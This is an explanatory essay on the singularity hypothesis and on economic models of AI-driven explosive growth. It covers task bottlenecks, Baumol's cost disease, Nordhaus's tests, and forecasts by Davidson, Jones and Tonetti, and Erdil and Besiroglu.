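Chalmers has an answer to the confusion, because a more general version of his argument replaces intelligence with some capacity, such as programming, that increases the ability to build systems with more of that capacity. But he has no good answer to the complaint about a single observation. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle that could keep a capacity from amplifying itself, and falls back on the argument that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

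### Weak and strong versions, and the copies of Ava

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson wrote *Rebooting the singularity* as a reply to critics including Thorstad. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis, which rests on strong growth assumptions, from a weak version that has better arguments behind it and faces weaker objections. The weak version, they argue, is nearly as worrying for AI safety. (The labels vary between writers. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), a weak singularity means that machines surpass human intelligence, and a strong one means that their intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.)

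This is a good reply to much of Thorstad's paper, but it gives up the most extreme takeoffs. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a similar position. It describes such takeoffs as highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could change what AI systems can do in a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's case against growth through many orders of magnitude could be entirely correct without weakening that second claim.

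Kirk-Giannini and Davidson keep the strong version and also build a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. One of its parameters, γ, describes how the number of AI researchers rises with effective compute (C A in the software model). Their default is γ = 1, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of researchers.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kirk-Giannini had posted the paper, objected that two copies of an AI are not like two people, because the copies are identical while human researchers each bring different ideas and training. Giving a chatbot twice as much thinking time does not make its answers twice as good either, since OpenAI's results show that linear gains in accuracy require exponential increases in compute.

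Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He asked the commenter to imagine a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that can duplicate her. The copies would start with the same ideas, but people retrain and come up with new ones. A laboratory that hires more engineers, by contrast, draws on a limited pool of talent, and later recruits will tend to be worse than Ava. He conceded that γ = 1 is not true by definition but was confident that γ is close to 1.

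The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas would add roughly their share. But a company staffed only by Avas would have her blind spots everywhere, and science often advances through disagreement between different people. The commenter also suspected a hidden assumption that AI will stop behaving like a language model and start behaving like a "little guy in the computer". This seems to be the source of the disagreement, because Kirk-Giannini's confidence rests on his assumption that a human-level machine researcher would be cognitively flexible. Running many copies of an AI without that flexibility might help much less.

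A singularity does not actually require γ to be 1. In the software model, if research labour is (C A)^γ instead of C A, the exponent becomes

ε = γλ − β

and growth accelerates when γ is above 1/r. With r = 1.2, γ has to be above about 0.83, so even a modest loss from duplication could stop the acceleration. With r = 3, anything above a third would do. The Ava example makes it plausible that early copies are worth at least as much as new recruits. It is much weaker evidence that the millionth copy would be, and a loop that runs through many orders of magnitude depends on copies like that one.

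## Full automation and the tasks that stay scarce

Research and production both consist of many tasks, and machines may become extremely good at some of them while people or slow equipment still do the rest. Even a million copies of an AI, for example, would have to wait for an experiment to finish. Economists have built several models of this situation, and in most of them growth explodes only if machines eventually take over every essential task.

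### What one slow task does to the total

Suppose that a product needs two tasks, and that x and z are the amounts of each. Economists often combine such tasks with the formula

Y = (½ x^ρ + ½ z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Let x and z both start at 1, which makes the total Y equal to 1 as well. Then a new machine raises x to 1,000, while z stays where it was.

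If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2 / (1/x + 1/z). When x is 1,000 and z is 1, Y is 2 / 1.001, or 1.998. A thousandfold improvement in one of the two tasks does not quite double the total. Most of the gain comes by the time x reaches 10, when Y is 1.82.

| σ | Y when x is 1,000 | Y when x is infinite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 16.6 | 512 |
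| 1 | 31.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 266 | infinite |

For any σ below 1, Y has a ceiling, which in this example is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The ceiling depends heavily on σ: it is 512 when σ is 0.9 but about 1.35 when σ is 0.3. Once Y is near its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as z does, however quickly x improves.

The example also holds z fixed, which somewhat understates the possible gain. If half of the budget used to go on x, and x now costs almost nothing, that money can be spent on z instead. z then doubles, and with σ at 0.5 the total approaches 4 instead of 2, so moving resources raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

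In 1967, the economist William Baumol described the same pattern across whole industries. Industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, often end up as a smaller part of the economy because their prices fall faster than the quantity they sell rises. Spending shifts to industries that are hard to improve, which then slow average productivity growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the two-task example with σ at 0.5, task x's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent.

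Computers may be an example of this. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, despite enormous progress in chips.

### From automated production to automated research

Aghion and colleagues built their models of AI from tasks like these. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which has been going on for at least 200 years, and ask what happens when machines can do everything.

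If machines do every task in the production of goods, output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. The number of workers no longer matters. If people invest a share s of output, machines wear out at rate d and technology improves at rate g, output grows at the rate g + sA − d. With an investment share of 20 percent, wear of 5 percent a year, technology that improves by 2 percent a year and a starting A of 0.4, output initially grows by 5 percent a year. Its annual growth rate reaches 13 percent after 35 years, 29 percent after 70 and 61 percent after 105. This is a Type I explosion, and it requires full automation of production and technology that keeps improving for reasons outside the model.

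A Type II explosion requires technology to respond to output. In another of their examples, people still make the goods but machines do all the research:

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

This is essentially the loop of machine researchers in Trammell and Korinek's model, with λ set to 1, so it explodes if β is below 1.

Both explosions disappear if the tasks are essential (σ below 1) and people keep a fixed share of them. Even steady progress toward full automation may not produce an explosion. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human research tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, this has the same effect as increasing the research workforce by 4 percent a year. Technology then grows only exponentially, even as the automated share approaches 100 percent.

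With σ equal to 1, a singularity is possible even if people keep some tasks forever. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. If technology raises output one for one and population is constant, the condition for a Type II explosion is

b > (1 − a) β

When machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, the condition holds for any β below 1. If they do 80 percent of the tasks in production and half in research, it holds for any β below 2.5. Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof of this result, so the condition stands. When σ is above 1, explosive growth follows under fairly general conditions even without automation, because a growing stock of capital can substitute for researchers. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to regard σ below 1 as the natural case.

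In their last example, they divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let an AI improve its own cognitive productivity according to the basic equation with ε above zero, so intelligence explodes. But if production also needs physical tasks, output may rise only modestly. Output can explode too only if the superintelligence can speed up progress at physical tasks without limit.

They have three reservations about this. Machines may never learn some essential tasks. Ideas may get harder to find too quickly for a singularity to occur, as Thorstad later argued. Some tasks may be hard to improve whether people or machines do them. For example, computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and cannot exceed thermodynamic limits.

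Their remaining worry is about incentives. If each innovation displaces the one before it, and innovations come faster and faster, each one stays profitable for less and less time. If some step of research still needed people, firms would stop paying for it, and growth would taper off. This seems less troubling than the other reservations, since governments already pay for a lot of research that no firm would fund.

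### Nordhaus's tests

How easily machines can replace other inputs can partly be measured. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a singularity in American data. He argues that fast progress in computing need not affect the whole economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. If information can easily replace these (σ above 1), spending shifts toward the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. If it cannot, even enormous progress in computing eventually stops affecting growth.

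A simulation of the optimistic case assumes constant labour, a 10 percent annual improvement in the productivity of capital, and a σ of 1.25. Little seems to happen for several decades, but growth is extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also rise at an accelerating rate, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Because technology improves at a steady rate in this model, the result is a Type I explosion.

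Nordhaus then lists what one should see if the economy were on such a path.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 and hard to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
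| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | A rise overall, but a recent fall for computers | Positive |
| Unmeasured computing gains showing up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Two of the six tests are positive, but neither points to a singularity soon. Nordhaus defines a singularity here as growth above 20 percent a year, which occurs in the simulation when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become 80 percent of all capital.

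In a separate test using consumer spending data since 1929, products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol would have expected. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The number of indicators pointing toward a singularity has been fairly stable across versions of Nordhaus's paper. According to Futurism, it was two of seven in the first version, which Nordhaus circulated in 2015. He published the final version in a journal in 2021. Newer figures used by Jones and Tonetti do not change the result much. They put capital's share of American business income at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. At that pace, the share would reach 80 percent around 2120.

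The tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by 2014, but much weaker evidence about the future, partly because a straight-line projection is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate. The elasticity between capital and labour also shouldn't be treated as fixed, because the measured value reflects the tasks that machines can do now and changes when machines become able to do new ones. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, growth explodes while capital's share of income stays near 37 percent, so an observer waiting for that share to reach 80 percent would miss the explosion.

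### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links", since the worst one limits the whole chain. In their model, people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people improve very slowly.

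They then use the model to interpret American data, with σ set to 0.3. In private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. A summary of an earlier talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

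These numbers should be read with some caution, because Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks firms had automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". The resulting share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

A simple calculation shows how strong weak links are at σ = 0.3. If some set of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy, and machines become infinitely productive at it, output rises by a factor of

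(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work might be a third of the economy, and infinite productivity there would raise output by a little under 20 percent. If σ were 0.75 instead, the same change would more than triple output. The formula leaves out any benefit from moving former cognitive workers to other jobs and any effect on research.

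The full model includes research. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output pays for more research. Ideas quickly get harder to find, with λ set to 1 and β to 3. Jones and Tonetti run two versions of this model.

In the cautious version, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate that private business has improved since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without acceleration. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

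The long-run result depends on one number, which measures how strongly the whole loop feeds on itself. Growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the cautious one, so the cautious version only just avoids an explosion. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 1.7 percent in the cautious version. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the result is 1.3, and the cautious version explodes too. With half the pace of automation it is about 0.6, nowhere near an explosion. Neither σ nor x is known well enough to rule out either of these outcomes. The slow start is a sturdier result than the eventual destination.

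Critics have mostly objected to the slow start. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. That objection disputes the speed but not the mechanism. It has some force, since even the fast version bases its speed on the history of computers, which has no precedent for AI that could do most office work.

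### Bottlenecks inside research

Limits on output do not necessarily limit research, which has its own mix of tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much faster a research field would advance if AI took over some of its work. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The elasticity of substitution between their tasks (σ) is below 1, and his main examples set it to 0.5.

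About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times faster. But many of those machines are microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators, which do not improve just because AI does. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely intelligent would make progress 1.44 times faster.

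Taking over people's tasks matters much more. With infinitely capable machines, and setting aside the problem of laboratory equipment, the maximum speed-up depends on how many of the human tasks they take over:

| Share of human research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

However intelligent AI is, it must therefore do slightly more than half of what human researchers do now to produce a tenfold speed-up. If it does 80 percent, machines only need to be about ten times as productive as today's. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

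Putting the equipment back changes the last rows a lot. Suppose that AI does all the human tasks perfectly, but telescopes, materials and the like still account for a sixth of the original budget and never improve. By the same formula, progress can be at most 36 times faster. Full automation of human work would then still leave a bottleneck. (In AI research, the comparable scarce input might be computing power.)

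The evidence for σ = 0.5 is suggestive at best. Jones and a co-author estimated how the abilities of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical result was about 0.5. But that study covered people working with other people, not with machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. The likely reason, given by Charles Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The example shows that faster calculation alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that could also choose the matrix.

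The rest of the economy also limits the gains from faster research. If drug design speeds up tenfold but construction does not, Baumol's cost disease limits the overall gain a second time, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". He adds that much smaller effects would still be historic. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times higher, instead of about 15 times.

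### Full automation as a result of the model

Those who expect explosive growth can accept nearly all of this and still argue that, if machines eventually take over every task, weak links delay the explosion without preventing it. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone. The argument is mathematically correct, but it assumes that full automation will happen, and happen soon enough to matter. Davidson and colleagues use their 2026 model to examine the separate problem of how fast automation has to advance.

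Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, try to derive full automation instead of assuming it. Their idea is that work produces the data that machines need to learn the work. Every delivery, operation or legal case leaves a record, and an AI trained on enough records becomes good at the task. In the model, the data on a task equals its starting stock plus everything produced since, and the productivity of machines at that task is proportional to

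D^η

where D is the data and η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so that each extra record helps less than the one before.

Suppose that tasks are essential and that automation stopped before machines could do the last ones. People would keep doing those tasks, and data on them would keep accumulating. Machines would also keep improving at the tasks they already did, so Baumol's mechanism would make them cheap relative to workers. Eventually a machine would be the cheaper way to do the next task, which contradicts the assumption that automation had stopped. With σ below 1, the economy therefore moves toward full automation from any starting point. Scarcity helps to replace human workers in this model, although it protects them in others.

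With a fixed stock of machines, this process is very slow. The share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time, and there is no explosion. That changes if people can invest in more machines. A stripped-down version with full automation shows why. Output is Y = D^η K. Data grows by the amount of output, and capital by a share s of output, so if machines do not wear out, K eventually becomes roughly s times D. Substituting gives

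dD/dt = s D^(1+η)

which is the basic equation with ε = η. Any η above zero leads to a singularity, even if extra data helps very little. A low η does put it further off. If data initially grows by 5 percent a year, the singularity comes after 40 years with η = 0.5 and after 200 years with η = 0.1.

Steep diminishing returns cannot stop this loop, even though a β above λ is enough to stop the loop in AI software. The difference is that machines now do all of production, including making more machines. When a equals 1, the right-hand side of the condition b > (1 − a) β is zero, so it no longer matters how hard ideas are to find. Farboodi and colleagues prove the result for the full model, with machines that wear out and households that choose how much to save. Unlike Nordhaus, they do not need σ to be above 1. Workers do worse than in Nordhaus's simulation, because their wages eventually stagnate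 while output explodes.

The proof rests on some strong assumptions. It assumes that data never goes out of date and that the list of tasks is fixed, so no new work appears that machines have yet to learn. The finite-time result also treats all tasks as alike, which Farboodi and colleagues call a mostly cosmetic simplification. Finally, the proof assumes that a machine's productivity has no upper limit as data accumulates. They base this assumption on the finding that AI models' errors fall as a power of the amount of training data, and on what they call a "substantial!" assumption that economic productivity is the inverse of the error. If productivity had a ceiling, even a very high one, the fully automated economy would grow exponentially at most.

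The model also assumes that machines become good at any task given enough data. It explains why automation continues and when machines take over each task, but it assumes from the start that full automation is possible. For many tasks, ordinary work does not yet produce usable data, so AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to create it. Farboodi and colleagues expect this shortage to be temporary, which is plausible for legal work but less obviously so for a job that consists of being trusted by somebody.

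### If some tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades at least, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If a fixed share of essential tasks is never automated, their model has no singularity. Growth accelerates for a while, then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

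The acceleration could still be large. Once machines can do unlimited amounts of every other task, all workers can move to the tasks that are left. By the model's formulas, output per person would then level off at about 8 times its 2023 level if 5 percent of tasks stayed human, 18 times if 3 percent did and 85 times if 1 percent did, not counting any improvement in the people themselves. If the share of human tasks were small enough, an economy could follow an explosive path a long way before levelling off.

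No one will be able to tell from growth figures which of these futures is coming. In the cautious version of the model, the growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years whether all tasks are automated, humans permanently do 3 percent of them, or the human share shrinks toward zero.

New kinds of work could also keep the human share from ever reaching zero. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled an economy in which innovation creates new tasks for people as machines take over old ones. Nordhaus thinks that a true superintelligence would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. But he calls this argument highly speculative, and it assumes that superintelligence will arrive, which is itself in dispute.

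It also matters which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so anything that limits output also limits research. This makes the model much simpler, but it implies that a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows chip design. Parents might well insist on human teachers forever, and measured output would then grow slowly, as Baumol's cost disease implies. But machines could still run the laboratories, mines and chip factories, so technology could advance explosively even while total output grew slowly. A permanently human or slow task would stop the loop only if research or machine-building required it. A clinical trial that must follow human patients for ten years would be such a task for medicine, but not for computer design.

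## Forecasts of explosive output growth and the objection that infinite output is absurd

Researchers have studied how fast output would grow if AI could do every kind of work. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the chance of "explosive growth" by 2100, defined as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent in a year. That is about ten times the usual rate and would double output in a little over two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They used nearly the same threshold but measured growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a recovery from a disaster would not count.

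Explosive growth in this sense does not require infinite output. But both forecasts rely on models in which output becomes infinite, and critics take that as a reason to distrust them.

### When output can buy every input

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital and technology are accumulable because firms can spend part of their output on machines and research. Labour stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition, but an AI that could do any job would make it accumulable again.

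Suppose a country doubles its machines and workers and changes nothing else. It can copy every factory and staff each copy the same way, so output doubles. This requires no new technology, because any number of factories can use the same design. If the country also improves its technology, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. When output can buy every input, each doubling of output pays for a doubling of the inputs, which then more than doubles output, so growth accelerates.

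Diminishing returns to research weaken this effect without necessarily cancelling it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is

Y = A K^α

where K includes AI workers as well as ordinary machines. Technology follows the idea production function, with research effort as one more thing that output buys. In the long run, doubling the resources for research multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β), so doubling everything multiplies output by

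2^(α + λ/β)

Growth therefore accelerates if α + λ/β is above 1. This is the same condition as in Kremer's population model, with machines in place of people. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates put λ/β at about 0.32, so growth accelerates there if α is above 0.68. If α is 1, as the factory-copying argument implies, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5.

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If α were 0.7, doubling the inputs would multiply output by only 2.03, and ε would be about 0.02. An economy that relied on this feedback alone would need about 1,500 years to go from 3 percent growth to 30 percent. Anyone forecasting explosive growth this century must assume either that the condition holds by a wide margin or that something else raises growth first.

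Erdil and Besiroglu offer such a thing in a second argument, which assumes no technical progress at all. Savings pay for both AI workers and machines, and the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. At the hardware prices of the time, and with a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, an AI worker would have cost about $15,000, so saving 20 percent of output was enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as that, people would have to save everything they produced. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which makes an AI worker 16 times cheaper after a decade. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which physical work would require. It also contains no singularity, because growth is fast but constant.

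### Automating production and automating research

In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek treat automating production and automating research separately, and the two have quite different effects.

Automating production raises the growth rate, because machines can then build more machines without needing more workers. If technology doesn't improve, growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. Natural resources weaken this effect, but most of it remains. If 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, slightly more than now, output in the long run grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with about 1.5 times today. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would then produce growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

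Automating research can make growth accelerate, but on its own it may have little effect. If people still make all the goods, growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 1. With an economy-wide λ/β of about a third, automating research only raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

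In the short run, though, research could speed up a great deal before a shortage of chip-factory workers slowed it down. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the chips Nvidia had sold by early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The automated researchers could also work out how to automate production, which Davidson finds the most convincing reason to expect explosive growth from automated research.

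When machines do both, the condition for acceleration becomes easy to meet. If resources account for 5 percent of income, α is 0.95 and λ/β only has to exceed 0.05, which is less than a sixth of the ratio estimated for the American economy.

### Infinite output before Christmas

The economist Robert Solow remarked that saying a quantity will eventually pass every bound is very different from saying that "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". On this view, a model that predicts infinite output must contain a false assumption, so there is no reason to believe its less extreme predictions either.

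The first half of the objection is right. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) develops a version of it for AI systems. The paper derives ceilings on the speed of improvement from limits on power, cooling and memory bandwidth, and shows when such ceilings make a finite-time singularity impossible.

Davidson agrees that output cannot be infinite but denies that this discredits forecasts of explosive growth. Scientific theories are often accurate only within some range, and the feedback loop between research and output would end once an economy used its resources in the best possible way, because further research could not raise output. Some models, including those with Type I explosions, also produce explosive growth without infinite output. Even if technology reached a ceiling, a fully automated economy could continue to grow exponentially,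 perhaps very fast, by building more machines.

The standard reply is that the model holds until some limit intervenes. This is logically sound but easy to say. Von Foerster and his co-authors could have said the same of their population equation in 1960, and the population growth rate began to fall eight years later. A forecaster needs the model to hold long enough for growth to reach 30 percent, and the reply is no reason to think it will.

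### How many doublings are left

The table estimates how many times output could double before reaching some of the limits. It uses Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, along with a higher estimate for sunlight from Trammell and Korinek, and assumes that output needs land, energy and computing in the same proportions as now.

| Limit | Possible increase | Doublings | Years at 30 percent growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
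| Habitable land, if people built on all of it | 67 times | 6 | 16 |
| Sunlight, lower estimate | 1,100 times | 10 | 27 |
| Sunlight, higher estimate | 5,000 times | 12 | 32 |
| Physically possible computing on Earth, in human-equivalent workers | 10 million times | 23 | 61 |

Raw materials are harder to count. Trammell and Korinek note that rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so their supply depends mostly on having enough energy to mine and refine them. Natural resources also receive less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising, as it should if they were becoming a serious bottleneck. Even if resources could not be replaced, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that growth would keep accelerating until the resource share of income reached about a third.

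Whether this is enough room depends on how the economy gets to 30 percent growth. On a smooth hyperbolic path, the growth rate is proportional to Y^ε. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for ε, growth becomes ten times faster only after output has risen 66-fold, which would use up nearly all the land. With ε at 0.3, output has to rise more than 2,000-fold, which is more than the lower estimate for sunlight allows. A gradual climb could therefore run into a limit before growth became explosive.

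A sudden jump in growth would leave more room for expansion before resources ran out. If automating production raised growth to 30 percent within a few years, the land would last about 16 years and the sunlight about 30. Using either more efficiently would extend these times. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly conclude that neither land nor energy would prevent explosive growth if automating the whole economy took no more than 20 years. The infinite-output objection is therefore weak against a short burst of growth, but it has some force against simply extending the historical curve.

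Other limits concern speed, since an economy with room to grow may still be unable to build quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu added delays of a few years between investment and its results to their model, and growth fell only slightly. They also made a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies and has met one new bottleneck, the slow growth of the human population. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. One past bottleneck is very little evidence for any such estimate, and they thought the true figure was substantially lower because land, energy and capital all seem to leave room for more growth.

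Someone who predicts 30 percent growth has to show that nothing is likely to stop the economy over the next several doublings, and someone who calls such growth impossible has to name a limit that would stop it sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu make a fair part of the case that land and energy won't stop it. Their case is less complete for permits, construction crews and specialised factories, which could limit growth long before the supply of sunlight does.

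### The knife-edge

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes a different criticism, based on the equation Y = A K^α with technology held fixed. If α is exactly 1, growth is steady. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually dies out, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity. The essay calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics", and nobody can measure α precisely enough to know whether it would be above or below 1 in an automated economy.

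Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, published two months earlier, already contained an answer. When technology also improves, λ/β is added to α, so any α above about 0.68 is enough, which is a broad range with no threshold at 1. Davidson had argued in 2021 that the objection applies instead to steady exponential growth, which in most growth models requires some parameter to have exactly one value, as in the basic equation with ε = 0. The last 150 years of steady growth might therefore be a temporary phase.

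Some models avoid this problem. In one by the economist Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep appearing and spread the research over more and more products, at just the pace that keeps growth steady. The model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time. Davidson finds both implications implausible.

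The Foundation for American Innovation's essay rejects the 0.68 threshold for two main reasons. The first is that 0.32 is an estimate of the returns to research under present conditions, and those returns would drift toward zero as AI researchers multiplied, unless there was a major breakthrough. The second, which resembles Peretto's model, is that increasing returns in each firm need not add up to increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and many ideas about pizza are useless for making them.

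The original knife-edge objection fails because the condition holds over a wide range. The objection that research returns may fall at larger scales is stronger, but with production automated and resources at 5 percent of income, λ/β would have to fall from 0.32 to below 0.05 before growth stopped accelerating. That could happen, and nobody has measured research returns at anything like that scale.

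The essay also questions whether people could consume so much. The comedian Jay Leno owns more cars than most people could afford, but has only 24 hours a day to drive them, and robots that made Mars habitable would not improve life for people on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if measured output did not, so part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since the essay predicts that AI will accelerate growth, possibly dramatically, but not to a sustained 30 percent.

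### Regulation, slow adoption and money

Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the control of AI to resemble that of nuclear weapons more than that of nuclear power. Governments would restrict AI, but its military and economic advantages would be so large that some governments would always be tempted to cheat.

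Davidson makes the related point that one willing country would be enough. If a country with a tenth of world output grew by 40 percent a year while the rest grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than half of the total within eight years. But it would need chips and raw materials, which other countries might refuse to sell.

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay argues that present institutions could not survive 30 percent annual growth, and that forecasters who predict it are implicitly predicting huge violations of property rights. China grew about 10 percent a year for long periods, but from a much lower base. The essay's argument seems right for countries where a new power line can take years to approve. But it depends on what governments will tolerate, which a military rival could change quickly.

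Slow adoption lowers annual growth by spreading the gains over more years. If full automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that 30 to 40 years was the slowest plausible transition, and over 35 years the same increase averages 30 percent a year. The growth rate depends as much on the size of the gain as on the delay. A hundredfold increase over 35 years averages 14 percent a year.

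The growth models mostly leave out limits on funding, because in them a fixed share of output automatically becomes new machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, people save 20 percent of output, and growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment, or 14 percent of output, goes into AI workers. On Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that building AI data centres, power systems and chips will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of American GDP a year, far below 14 percent but still a larger share than the booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple for the technology companies' investment to pay off. Investors could stop funding the expansion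 well before any physical limit mattered.

### The odds, then and now

In a 2021 report, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent. Its conclusion gives a more cautious figure of "more than 10 percent", which combines a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth. Economists were far more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey the report cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey had no questions about AI or about outcomes with a probability below 10 percent.

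Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all jobs, and called any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. They described Davidson's 30 percent estimate as conditional on advanced AI, but it already includes the chance that such AI is never developed, so the two estimates are closer than they look. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay contains no estimate, and Trammell and Korinek decline to offer one.

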